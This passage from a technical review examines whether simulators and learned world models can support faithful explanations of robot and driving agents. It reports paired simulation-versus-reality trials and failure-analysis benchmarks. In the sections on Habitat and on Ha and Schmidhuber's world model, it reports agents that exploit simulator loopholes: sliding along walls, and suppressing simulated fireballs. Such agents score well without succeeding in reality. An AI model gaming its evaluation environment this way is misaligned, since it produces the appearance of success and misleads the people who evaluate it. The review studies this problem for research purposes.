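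In one example, vehicle 0 stays in its lane when vehicle 1 is absent from the simulation. If vehicle 0 has to stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, the drive becomes less safe and less efficient. The explanation is that vehicle 1's lane change blocked the way.

The method's main assumption is that a simulator can approximate both how the vehicles move and how all the drivers decide. In the experiments, the simulator was two-dimensional with a fixed road layout, and search algorithms steered every vehicle. Real drivers may behave differently. If the driver of vehicle 1 would have braked to let vehicle 0 pass, vehicle 0 could have stayed in its lane safely, and the explanation would be wrong even if the simulator's physics were perfect.

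An earlier version of the paper, by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), gives results for five language models on ten simulated scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, graded the explanations by comparing them with the researchers' own. Access to the simulator raised the correctness grade for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude 3.5 also tried to predict a vehicle's goal and next action from each explanation. With simulator access, goal predictions improved for four models and stayed the same for the fifth, while action predictions improved for two and got worse for three.

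The correctness result is weaker than it looks. AXIS produces an explanation after every round, about five on average, and Gyevnár and colleagues reported the one with the best combined grade for correctness and user preference. The language model without a simulator produced only one. The best of five noisy grades tends to be higher than a single grade even if the simulator contributes nothing, and the standard errors were about as large as the smaller improvements. The goal and action predictions were not used to choose the explanation, so they are better evidence, but their results are mixed.

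The language model can also introduce errors that don't come from the simulator. Llama 3.3 sometimes removed an unrelated vehicle in a late round and then based its whole explanation on that last result. The quality of its explanations dropped, then mostly recovered one round later. Checking such an explanation therefore requires checking both the simulation and the model's account of it.

It is possible to explain driving without a simulator. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a method that counts events in recordings of real traffic. For each situation s, it estimates how often the vehicle takes an action a and how often a new situation s′ follows:

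P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The method then adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in a desired event, such as stopping to let a pedestrian cross. The total counts as the vehicle's intention to bring about that event. If the intention to avoid a collision was high and stopping helped avoid one, this explains why the vehicle stopped.

The first factor describes the vehicle's choices and the second describes the road. Montese points out that either can produce a high total, so a vehicle may seem determined to do something that the traffic makes almost unavoidable. To separate the two, Montese is developing a second measure, the highest total the vehicle could reach if it chose every action with the event in mind. Separating them would also help when a vehicle moves to a new city, where its habits may stay the same but the traffic changes. The recordings bring the explanation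 closer to real roads than a two-dimensional simulator does, but they contain few examples of actions that vehicles rarely take, and they can't settle individual counterfactuals.

### Where researchers tested the methods

A related group of methods looks for a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied these only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. The lookahead methods have been tested in a somewhat wider range of environments, but those tests also took place in simulation or on recorded data, as did the tests of Yau and colleagues' belief maps.

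| Method | Source of the model behind the explanation | Environment of the test | What the researchers compared it with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrasting rollouts (van der Waa and colleagues) | A given or learned transition model | Small grid world | People's preferences |
| CrystalBox (Patel and colleagues) | A simulator that replays traces | The same simulator with held-out traces, recorded for streaming and synthetic for congestion control | Returns in the simulator |
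| Imagined futures (Wenninghoff) | The agent's own world model | Prototype only | Nothing yet |
| Reverse world model (Singh and colleagues) | Networks trained on the agent's experience | Crafter with one object changed | The change the researchers had made |
| Videos of unfamiliar states (Frost and colleagues) | The agent's training simulator | The same four rooms with a different start | The agent's behaviour from the new start |
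| FAX (Kim and colleagues) | None for the tests, which run the policy on edited states | Crafter and three tabular datasets | The choices of the policy or classifier |
| AXIS (Gyevnár and colleagues) | A two-dimensional traffic simulator | Ten simulated driving scenarios | The researchers' own explanations |

These experiments did not test any of the seven methods on a real system in operation. CrystalBox came closest, using network conditions recorded from real viewers' connections.

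## Paired trials of physics simulators against real robots and vehicles

Robotics researchers have often compared simulated futures with real ones to learn whether they can choose between policies in a simulator instead of running each one on a real robot. They usually run paired trials, with the same policy starting from matching conditions in a simulator and in reality. These trials are the most direct evidence of how well physics simulators predict what a robot will achieve. But they aren't meant to check explanations, and most compare success rates over many runs, whereas a lookahead explanation is about one run.

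### How a paired trial works

A trial by Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, shows the steps:

1. They put cardboard obstacles in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, in three layouts of increasing difficulty.
2. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation.
3. They trained nine navigation policies in simulated copies of other buildings. Each policy had to drive a small wheeled robot along five legs per layout.
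4. They ran every leg three times in the simulator and three times on the real robot, with the same starting points, headings and goals. This took 405 runs in each, and the real ones took about 40 hours.
5. For each policy, they compared the average result in the simulator with the average result in reality.

The outcome is one pair of numbers per policy, and two scores are in common use for summarising such pairs. The first is the Pearson correlation. If xᵢ is the simulated success rate of policy i, yᵢ is its real success rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

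r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation coefficient is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, about 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two problems with r. It drops when the relation between simulated and real success rates is curved, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly. And if all the policies do about equally well in reality, a little noise can change it drastically. They therefore propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates; otherwise it is 0. MMRV is the largest violation involving each policy, averaged over all policies. A score of 0 is best, and swapping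 two nearly equal policies raises the score only slightly.

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 90%, 60% and 50%, and three simulators give these results:

| | Reality | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 90% | 45% | 50% | 20% |
| Policy B | 60% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Policy C | 50% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.84 | −0.58 |
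| MMRV | | 0 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

Simulator 2 ranks only B and C in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.10. The largest violation is 0 for A and 0.10 for B and C, so the average is 0.07. Simulator 3 ranks the best policy last. Its largest violations are 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.40 for C, which average 0.37.

Simulator 1 gets a perfect score on both measures even though it halves every success rate. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots in a learned simulator, adds a third score to measure this kind of bias. The score, called mean bias error, is the average of the simulated minus the real success rates. In the example it is −33 percentage points for all three simulators, so it shows the bias but not whether the ranking is good.

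These scores can mislead when few policies are tested. If the simulated and real results of three policies were unrelated random numbers drawn from bell curves, their correlation would still exceed 0.88 about 16% of the time. Some researchers get more data points by pooling tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn partly from human demonstrations, calculates its correlation over 16 combinations of method and task. But pooling can hide errors. Suppose two methods succeed in the real world 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% of the time on a hard one. If the simulator swaps the two methods' success rates on both tasks, the pooled correlation is still 0.96, because the simulated rates are still much higher on the easy task. *H2RBench* also reports rank violations within each task, which would reveal the swap.

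### Sliding along walls

Kadian and colleagues first tested Habitat with essentially the settings of a 2019 competition. All but one of the nine policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along obstacles when it hit them. Some agents learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, which the real robot cannot do because its bump sensors force it to stop on contact. The simulator also measured each sliding step as a straight line, which could pass through the wall, so a measured path could be shorter than the shortest one possible in the room.

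The researchers then switched sliding off:

| | Competition settings | Sliding off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path efficiency (success, weighted by how short the path was) | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by path efficiency, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The improvement is probably slightly overstated. Kadian and colleagues tested 11 levels of random motor noise with sliding on and off, and chose the combination with the highest correlation. They made that choice using the same nine policies and the same room for which they report the result, so the correlation could be lower in a new building. The best noise level was zero even though real motors are noisy, so their noise model may have been wrong. But the sliding problem itself is well supported. *Out of the Box* (2021) describes agents trained in Habitat that were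 run on the same type of robot and got stuck when they tried to slide along real walls.

Suppose an agent trained with sliding on stands next to a box, with its goal behind the box. A user asks why it drives forward instead of turning first. A lookahead explanation from the original simulator would be: "Driving forward takes the robot around the box and to the goal in fewer steps than turning first." This is faithful to the agent, which learned its values from such paths. But the real robot hits the box and stops, so turning first would have been better, contrary to the explanation. With sliding off, the simulator would correctly show the robot stuck against the box, but the user still wouldn't know why the agent drives into it.

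An agent's average score may not reveal that it relies on sliding. One of the three agents trained with sliding navigated by an ordinary colour camera. Its path efficiency fell from 0.80 in the original simulator to 0.61 in reality, but it still did better in reality than the two camera agents trained without sliding (0.33 and 0.44). Someone choosing by the real results alone would have picked the agent whose explanations were most likely to include impossible routes.

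### Simulated dangers on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares individual cases instead of averages. In its scenario, a self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The cases vary in when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The researchers ran many cases in a detailed simulation of GoMentum Station, a test track in California. They then selected representative safe and unsafe cases and repeated them on the track with the real car and a pedestrian dummy.

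Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. It makes sense that unsafe results were reproduced less often, because a near miss requires the car and the pedestrian to reach the same place at almost the same time, and a small timing error is more likely to prevent this than to cause it.

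If the same rates held for explanations, "the car brakes because it would otherwise come too close to the pedestrian" would be less reliable than "the car drives on because the pedestrian will be clear of it". They may not hold, because Fremont and colleagues tested what the car did, not what would have happened if it had acted differently, and they tested only one scenario, with cases they had selected. Some of the disagreement between simulation and track also came from the car's software, which doesn't always behave the same way. Even two simulations of the same case differed, though by less than simulation and track did.

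### Matching a simulator to a robot arm

Robot arms are harder to simulate than wheeled robots because they constantly touch and move things. SIMPLER, the simulator that Li and colleagues built, copies two common setups for robot arms. They did not try to reproduce everything a policy does in reality. They wanted only a simulator realistic enough to show which policy is better, and they focused on two mismatches:

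- Control: they replayed recorded commands from the real arm in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed the real path. With the original settings, the arm missed a can that the real one had picked up.
- Appearance: they put a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

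On three groups of tasks with one of the robots, the average correlation was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056. A common shortcut, measuring how well a policy predicts the actions in recorded demonstrations, had an average correlation of only 0.308 and an average MMRV of 0.375.

Making only part of a simulator more realistic can make its predictions worse. In a test with drawers, MMRV was 0.087 with no visual corrections and 0.050 with all of them. It rose to 0.142 when the researchers corrected the background and the drawer but not the arm. They suspect that the inconsistent appearance of the scene confused the policies.

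Li and colleagues also checked whether SIMPLER correctly predicts what makes a policy fail, which is closer to what an explanation needs. New table surfaces in plain colours lowered the success rate by 4% in reality and 2% in simulation, while patterned ones lowered it by 25% and 24%. In simulation, one policy was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm and another much less so. The researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference between the two policies.

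SIMPLER did worse in a later test with newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares it with two other simulators, REALM and VLA-Arena. The comparison used five vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and nine tabletop tasks, with 1,115 real runs and 11,800 simulated ones. The average correlation was 0.402 for SIMPLER, 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.785 for REALM. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the robot, tasks and policies were all different, but it does show that a simulator with a correlation of 0.924 on one robot can't be relied on to match it on the next.

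The same study measured which changes to a task do the most damage. For each policy, 0 marks the least damaging kind of change and 1 the most damaging, and the table gives averages over the five policies:

| | Appearance (such as lighting) | Wording of the instruction | Positions of objects | Unfamiliar objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
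| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | Not tested |

An engineer who used VLA-Arena to explain failures would blame the positions of objects, although unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem in reality. But the simulator's accuracy depended on what was changed. When the wording of the instruction changed, VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real trials, with a correlation of 0.987. When the appearance of the scene changed, the correlation was only 0.241. These figures are rough, since the researchers made only five real runs for each combination of policy, task and kind of change.

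### Simulators built from video

Newer systems build a simulated scene from video of the real one, which makes it much easier to match a particular room. An earlier study, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), suggests that matching matters. It reports a correlation with real-robot results of 0.895 for simulations that copied the real setup and −0.475 for a general simulated benchmark.

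Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, reconstruct a room from a few minutes of video and add 3D models of the objects. They tested VLAs in six pairs of real and simulated scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy in each. The average correlation was 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. For comparison, they also ran the policies on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark whose scenes do not copy real ones. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95% there, although in reality they ranged from poor to very good. As with the competition settings in Habitat, nearly everything worked in simulation, so success there said little about reality. (A learned video simulator also did poorly in their comparison, with an MMRV of 0.22.)

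PolaRiS achieves its high correlation only after the policies receive some extra training. Jain and colleagues trained each policy a little further on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated demonstrations. The simulated demonstrations came from other scenes and tasks, so they mainly adapted the policy to the simulator's appearance. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies reliably.

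This is a reasonable way to compare policies, but it complicates explanations because it changes the agent. If engineers deploy the original policy but run the adjusted copy in the simulator, the explanation describes what the copy would do. That explanation may forecast the result in the room more accurately, but it is less certain to be faithful to the deployed policy. Engineers could avoid this problem by deploying the adjusted policy.

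To find out why the extra training was necessary, Jain and colleagues mixed simulation and reality within a run. Performance did not drop when they gave a policy real camera images but moved the real arm along the simulated arm's path. It dropped by about 25% when they gave the policy simulated images while the real arm carried out its commands. In these three tasks, the simulator's images were a bigger problem than its model of how the arm moves. An explanation based on the simulator could therefore be wrong even if the simulated physics is right, because the policy would choose different actions when it sees the real scene. The experiment used only one policy, though, and the result may not extend to tasks with soft objects or complicated contact, which Jain and colleagues say simulators still handle badly.

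*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds the scene automatically from a single video and does not adjust the policies to the simulator. Across seven tasks with up to five policies each, it had an average correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. In the same trial, PolaRiS without its extra training had an average correlation more than 0.59 lower, so PolaRiS's results depend heavily on that training.

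SimFoundry's results for individual tasks show how little these scores reveal about the success rates themselves:

| Task | Real success rates | Simulated success rates | Correlation | MMRV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking dishes (three policies) | 100%, 100%, 40% | 34%, 64%, 0% | 0.883 | 0 |
| Putting a marker in a drawer (three policies) | 48%, 60%, 32% | 4%, 20%, 0% | 0.915 | 0 |
| Putting a marker in a cup (five policies) | 40%, 92%, 28%, 88%, 88% | 40%, 88%, 28%, 88%, 80% | 0.995 | 0.008 |

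For the cup, the simulated success rates are almost exactly right. For the dishes, we would predict from the simulator that the first policy would probably fail, but it succeeded in every real run. The simulator also shows the second policy 30 points ahead of the first, when in reality they were equally good. MMRV doesn't penalise this, because the difference between their real success rates is zero. It therefore doesn't detect false contrastive claims based on an advantage that exists only in the simulator.

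When Ranawaka and colleagues started the simulated drawer task with the drawer already open, the success rates rose from 4%, 20% and 0% to 52%, 76% and 36%, so opening the drawer was the main obstacle. This was also true in reality for the second policy, which almost always finished the task once the drawer was open. The simulation therefore matched reality on which step is hard, but that step failed far more often in simulation. Based on the simulation, it would be fairly safe to say that if a run fails, it will probably be at the drawer, but wrong to predict that a run will probably fail there.

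Other projects have hardly checked their simulators against reality. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built about a hundred simulated scenes from videos and collected 8,749 human judgements about which of two policies did better. But they compared simulation with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. If each comparison had been a coin toss, all three would have matched one time in eight. They explain that a fuller check would require physically rebuilding the scenes in the videos, and that they want to replace real-world testing. The policy rankings therefore have little support as predictions about real robots.

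They also found that every policy scored higher in four SIMPLER scenes than in their own 70 scenes based on the same collection of videos. They conclude that SIMPLER may overestimate the policies' performance. The difference could equally come from errors in their automatic reconstructions that make the tasks too hard. Without real runs in the same scenes, we can't tell which simulator's scores are closer to real performance.

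### From success rates to a single run

Identical success rates don't mean that the same runs succeed. Suppose a policy succeeds from seven of ten starting positions, both in the simulator and in reality. If the three failures happen at the same positions, the simulator predicts every run correctly. If they happen at entirely different positions, it predicts six of the ten incorrectly. If the two sets of failures are unrelated, it predicts 58% of runs correctly on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A paired trial that reports only success rates gives the same result in all three cases.

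Most of these trials can't show which case applies. Ranawaka and colleagues matched the range of starting positions but not always the exact positions, because they wanted to compare overall performance. Jain and colleagues did 20 real runs and 50 simulated ones, so the runs can't be paired one to one. Kadian and colleagues used identical starting points, so their data could show how often individual runs agreed, but they report averages. Only Fremont and colleagues give the share of individual cases with the same outcome in simulation and reality, and they compare the outcomes of whole runs, not of each action within a run.

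The trials compare policies that each act in their own way from start to finish, but a contrastive explanation compares two actions that the same policy could take at one moment. This is easier to get right in one respect, because both branches of the contrast use the same policy, whereas a ranking of policies can be distorted when unrealistic images affect some policies more than others. Errors in physics may also be harmless if they affect both branches. When Li and colleagues varied the mass of a can and the friction of the gripper and of drawer joints, success rates changed by up to 15%, but the ranking of the policies stayed largely correct.

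Sliding shortened only the routes that touched an obstacle, so the error didn't cancel out when routes were compared, and it made those routes look better than the others. Kadian and colleagues would have missed this error if they had tested only policies that keep well away from walls, just as testing a robot that always takes the corridor wouldn't show the ramp's real value.

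## Paired trials of learned world models: from success rates to reasons for failure

Agents trained in Habitat learned to drive into obstacles because the simulator let them slide along the surface. An agent can find the same kind of loophole in a learned world model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early example in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained a world model on recordings of a video game in which the player must dodge monsters' fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside that model. The agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting at all. It did very well in the model but badly in the actual game, where the monsters kept shooting. Saying that the agent moved this way because this would prevent fireballs would have explained its behavior faithfully, even though the movement didn't prevent them in the actual game.

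World models have since become able to generate video of real rooms, and robotics researchers use them, like physics simulators, to predict how well a policy will perform. Paired trials show how far these predictions can be trusted. The trials are a milder test than the one Ha and Schmidhuber's model failed, because the policies were usually trained outside the world model and had no chance to learn to exploit its errors.

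### Running a policy inside generated video

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, describe the closed loop for a robot arm with two fixed cameras and one on its wrist:

1. The world model starts with the camera images from the beginning of a real run. A separate program stores the positions of the arm's joints.
2. The policy receives the images, the joint positions and a written instruction, and returns a short series of joint movements.
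3. The program adds these movements to the stored joint positions and calculates where the gripper should now be.
4. The world model takes the gripper's path and the earlier images, and generates the next images.
5. The policy receives the new images, and the loop continues for 30 seconds.
6. A judge watches the finished video and scores it.

The loop receives no real data after the first images, so errors can accumulate. Step 3 also assumes that the arm does whatever the policy commands. Even when a real arm would jam against the table, the stored joint positions keep changing as if the arm had moved freely.

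A video model produces only pictures, so a person or another AI model has to decide what they show, which adds another source of error. A physics simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can check whether the carrot is on the plate.

### Success rates

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what four cameras on a two-armed robot will see. The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each run lasted 8 seconds, and people scored the videos. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials across all its experiments.

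The world model ranked the eight policies accurately, and the real success rates rose almost linearly with the predicted ones, but the predicted rates were too low. An engineer could use this model to pick the better policy, but should not rely on its prediction that a policy will probably fail.

The team also tested unfamiliar scenes. They edited the first image to add a toy, a coloured cloth or a new object to pick up, ran the policy in the edited scene, and rebuilt the scene in reality. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that extra toys would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, based on only four kinds of change.

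Some videos suggested reasons for the failures. In one, the policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, which was more familiar. Other videos revealed dangers, such as the simulated robot touching a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. The team saw the same behaviour when they set up the scene with real props. These examples show that the model can predict a specific failure correctly, but they don't show how often it does. In another video, a new object appeared spontaneously while the gripper was handling something else. If the policy had reacted to it, an explanation based on the video would have mentioned an object that didn't exist.

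Jeon and colleagues report an even closer match. They took the opening images from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robot arms in many places, and generated 4,186 videos with eight policies. Their scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard.

The way they scored the videos contributes to this figure. The language model GPT-4o scored each video from 0 to 5, with partial credit for runs that the world model had spoiled. For example, a run got 3 points if the generated object fell apart when the robot touched it, and 1 point if the object vanished while the robot was approaching. With plain success rates, the correlation was 0.901. Partial credit is a fair way to compare policies because it doesn't penalize them for the world model's errors, but it doesn't help with explanation. If a cup dissolves in the gripper, the video doesn't show what would have happened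 to a real cup, whatever the score. According to Jeon and colleagues, the model's failures occur mostly during contact with objects.

The judge also gave scores that were too high, averaging about one point above the human score in a comparison of about 100 videos, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. This doesn't lower the correlation if the scores are too high by the same amount for every policy.

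Another result from Jeon and colleagues shows that a high correlation reveals little about individual scenes. They edited the opening images so that the robot seemed to be in a spacecraft, a mine tunnel, an operating room or another unusual place, and ran the policies again. The correlation with the original leaderboard was still 0.970, although the leaderboard contains no trials in spacecraft or mines. Good policies apparently do better than bad ones almost anywhere, so a world model can rank them correctly even when it shows the wrong setting.

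### Single episodes

*WALL-SS* (X Square Robot Team, 2026) compared individual runs on a real robot with runs in the team's world model. The team tested five versions of a policy, from weak to strong, on six tasks such as pouring water, sliding a ring onto a rod and putting an item in a drawer. Each version attempted each task from 20 starting positions on the real robot and the same 20 in the world model, giving 600 pairs of runs. People labelled the runs as successes or failures without knowing which condition they were judging.

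The outcome was the same in 527 pairs, or 88%:

| | Success on the real robot | Failure on the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success in the world model | 240 | 45 |
| Failure in the world model | 28 | 287 |

The real robot succeeded in 45% of runs and the world model in 47.5%, so their outcomes would match by chance in about half of the pairs if they were unrelated. The observed agreement of 88% is far higher.

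This comparison makes the world model look somewhat better than it is, because tasks differ in difficulty and policies differ in strength. Suppose a strong policy succeeds on an easy task in 90% of runs, both in reality and in the model. The outcomes will then agree in 82% of pairs even if the model's failures are unrelated to the real ones. A fair baseline, calculated separately for each of the 30 combinations of task and policy, would be higher than 50%. But two real runs from the same position can also end differently, so even a perfect model would not reach 100%.

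The table also shows how far to trust each kind of forecast. The real robot succeeded in 84% of the runs where the world model predicted success and failed in 91% of the runs where it predicted failure. These figures depend on how good the policy is, even if the world model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a weak policy succeeds in only 10% of real runs, and the model still predicts success for 90% of the runs that succeed and 14% of those that fail. Only about 42% of the predicted successes would then be real, so the explanation "the robot does this because it will work" would be wrong more often than right.

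The world model predicted almost exactly how often the robot completed a grasp, but it overestimated success by 4 percentage points in moving and aligning objects and by 8 points in stages that depend on contact. The largest error, 12 points, was in how often the robot inserted an object after reaching that stage. An explanation that relies on an insertion going well therefore needs more checking than one about reaching for an object.

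Some of the 287 matching failures may match only by coincidence. The annotators counted a video as a failure if the generated scene broke down beyond repair. If the real robot dropped the object in the paired trial, the pair counts as a correct prediction, even though the video showed no drop. Researchers can find such cases only by comparing how the two runs failed.

### Reasons for failure

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares reasons for failure in paired trials of seven world models. In one example, a robot has to put a cloth in a basket. In the original run, it picks up the cloth and drops it. In the generated video, it tries to pick up the basket instead. Both runs fail, so comparing outcomes reveals no error. But an engineer who relied on the video would try to teach the robot which object to pick up, when its problem is a weak grip.

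Two of the benchmark's three reference environments, RoboTwin and LIBERO, are physics simulators. The third is a real G1 humanoid robot with two tasks. The most detailed results come from RoboTwin, where each of five policies ran 50 times on each of 20 tasks for a two-armed robot. Because RoboTwin is a simulator, these results show how well a learned simulator reproduces a hand-built one. Before the tests, Zhang and colleagues trained every world model further on examples from the relevant environment.

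Two experts classified each failed run as a planning failure (such as choosing the wrong object or the wrong order of steps) or an execution failure (such as missing a grasp or dropping something). They also noted the stage at which the run went wrong. These labels describe what is visible in the video, not why the policy chose its actions, so the benchmark tests accuracy about the environment more than fidelity to the agent.

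The error in the types of failure is

½(|p − p̂| + |e − ê|)

where p and e are the shares of all runs that end in planning and execution failures in the reference environment, and p̂ and ê are the same shares in the world model. The average error on RoboTwin was between 15.9 and 33.5 percentage points, depending on the world model. When Zhang and colleagues simply ran the policies in RoboTwin a second time, the error was 6.1 points, so chance explains only a small part of it.

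This measure combines errors in how often failures occur with errors in their type. Suppose 20% of runs in the simulator end in execution failures and none in planning failures, while in the world model 80% end in execution failures and again none in planning failures. The error is 30 points, although the world model gets the type of failure right and only produces too many failures. Finding out whether a model confuses one reason with another also requires looking at how the results vary between policies and stages.

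| | Correlation of success rates (RoboTwin) | Correlation of failure stages (RoboTwin) | Error in failure types (RoboTwin, points) | Error in failure types (G1, points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second run in the simulator | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6.1 | Not tested |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21.1 | 9.3 |
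| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 23.6 | Not tested |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 33.5 | 23.6 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22.4 | 16.2 |

The correlation of failure stages measures whether the policies that fail most often at a given stage in the simulator also fail most often there in the world model. It was close to zero for all seven models. DW05 was by far the best at predicting which policies succeed, but hardly better than the rest at predicting where they fail.

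In a task where the robot has to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of simulator runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's videos these figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer relying on them would have worked on placing instead of grasping. BWM's figures were close to the simulator's, at 66% and 10%. Disagreement between world models can be a warning, but nobody could have told from the videos alone which model was correct.

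Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can predict outcomes correctly while getting the reasons for them wrong. Their results support this only in part, because none of the seven models predicted outcomes well. The best correlation of success rates was 0.597, far below the figures for the Veo simulator and RoboWorld, though their comparison is stricter because it ranks policies separately within each task. Running the same test on a world model that correctly predicts 88% of single-episode outcomes would be more informative, because it would show whether such a model also gets most of the reasons right.

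### Small changes in the scene

The third part of the benchmark examines what makes a policy go from success to failure. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring steps in RoboTwin between which the success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points, and measured the success rates again with new runs. Then they ran the same policy in each world model, ten times at each step of a pair.

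This comes fairly close to testing a contrastive claim, because the two situations differ in only one respect. But they differ in the scene, and a lookahead explanation usually compares two actions in the same scene.

Even the best world model for each kind of change often failed to predict which of the two situations was worse. It was right 68.5% of the time when the object had moved, 59.0% when it had turned and 75.8% when its size had changed. Repeated simulator runs agreed 95–100% of the time. One policy always picked up a bottle turned by −60 degrees but never picked it up at −80 degrees. Four of the seven models predicted that the extra turn would help, one predicted no change, and two predicted that the success rate would fall, but only by 20 points.

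Across all seven models and 60 pairs, the predicted change was smaller than the one in the simulator in 400 of 420 comparisons, or 95.2%. This rate is partly a result of how the pairs were chosen, so it is limited evidence of a general tendency to understate differences. All the pairs involve a large change in the simulator, often from 100% to 0%, and a world model that guessed at random would also understate nearly all of these. The 420 comparisons also aren't independent, because the seven models share the same 60 pairs. But the figure does show that these models miss most of the sudden failures that an explanation should warn about.

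On LIBERO, the models did even worse. They predicted the direction of a change correctly in at most 17.5% of cases, partly because they often showed failure in both situations. World models can wrongly predict failure as well as success. Turning a book from 40 to 50 degrees lowered the policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% for both angles. In another LIBERO task, DreamDojo showed the robot failing to grasp a can of soup in 98–100% of runs, compared with 18–36% in the simulator.

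### The real humanoid robot

On the G1, Zhang and colleagues tested six world models with two tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes. They used four versions of the policy for each task and ran each version 50 times. The average error in the types of failure ranged from 9.2 to 23.6 percentage points, and was lower than on RoboTwin for five of the six models.

These figures are harder to interpret because nobody repeated the real runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. If a type of failure occurs in 30% of runs, two independent sets of 50 runs will differ by about 7 percentage points on average. The errors of the two best models, GE-Sim 2.0 and A2World, are only slightly larger than that, so these models may have predicted the frequency of each type of failure almost correctly.

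The stage at which the robot fails was harder to predict. A2World had the best correlation of failure stages for sweeping, 0.467, but only 0.055 for collecting clothes. These correlations are very uncertain because each task had only four policies, and two tasks are too few to say which world model is better in general.

The ranking of the models also changed between environments. DW05 had the smallest error in the types of failure on RoboTwin but the second-largest on the real robot. This may be because Zhang and colleagues started from a version, released by its developers, that was already adapted to RoboTwin. A good result against the simulator was a poor guide to which model would do well against the real robot. Zhang and colleagues did not test small scene changes on the G1, so the finding that models miss sudden failures applies only to simulators so far.

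### Why world models invent successes

*WALL-SS*, by the X Square Robot Team, traces invented successes to the shortage of failures in recorded demonstrations, where an object nearly always rises after a gripper closes around it. A world model trained on these demonstrations can learn that closing the gripper lifts the object without learning that the fingers have to touch it. It may then generate a "magnet-like grasp", in which the object moves across a visible gap into the gripper.

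The shortcut works well on held-out demonstrations of the same kind, so an ordinary test on them won't reveal it. It fails when a policy misses the object by a few millimetres, which is when someone is most likely to ask for an explanation.

The written instruction may add to the problem, though this is unproven. The world model in *WALL-SS* receives the instruction, while RoboWorld's does not. A model that has learned what usually follows the words "put the ring on the rod" could generate that result even if the robot's movements don't lead to it.

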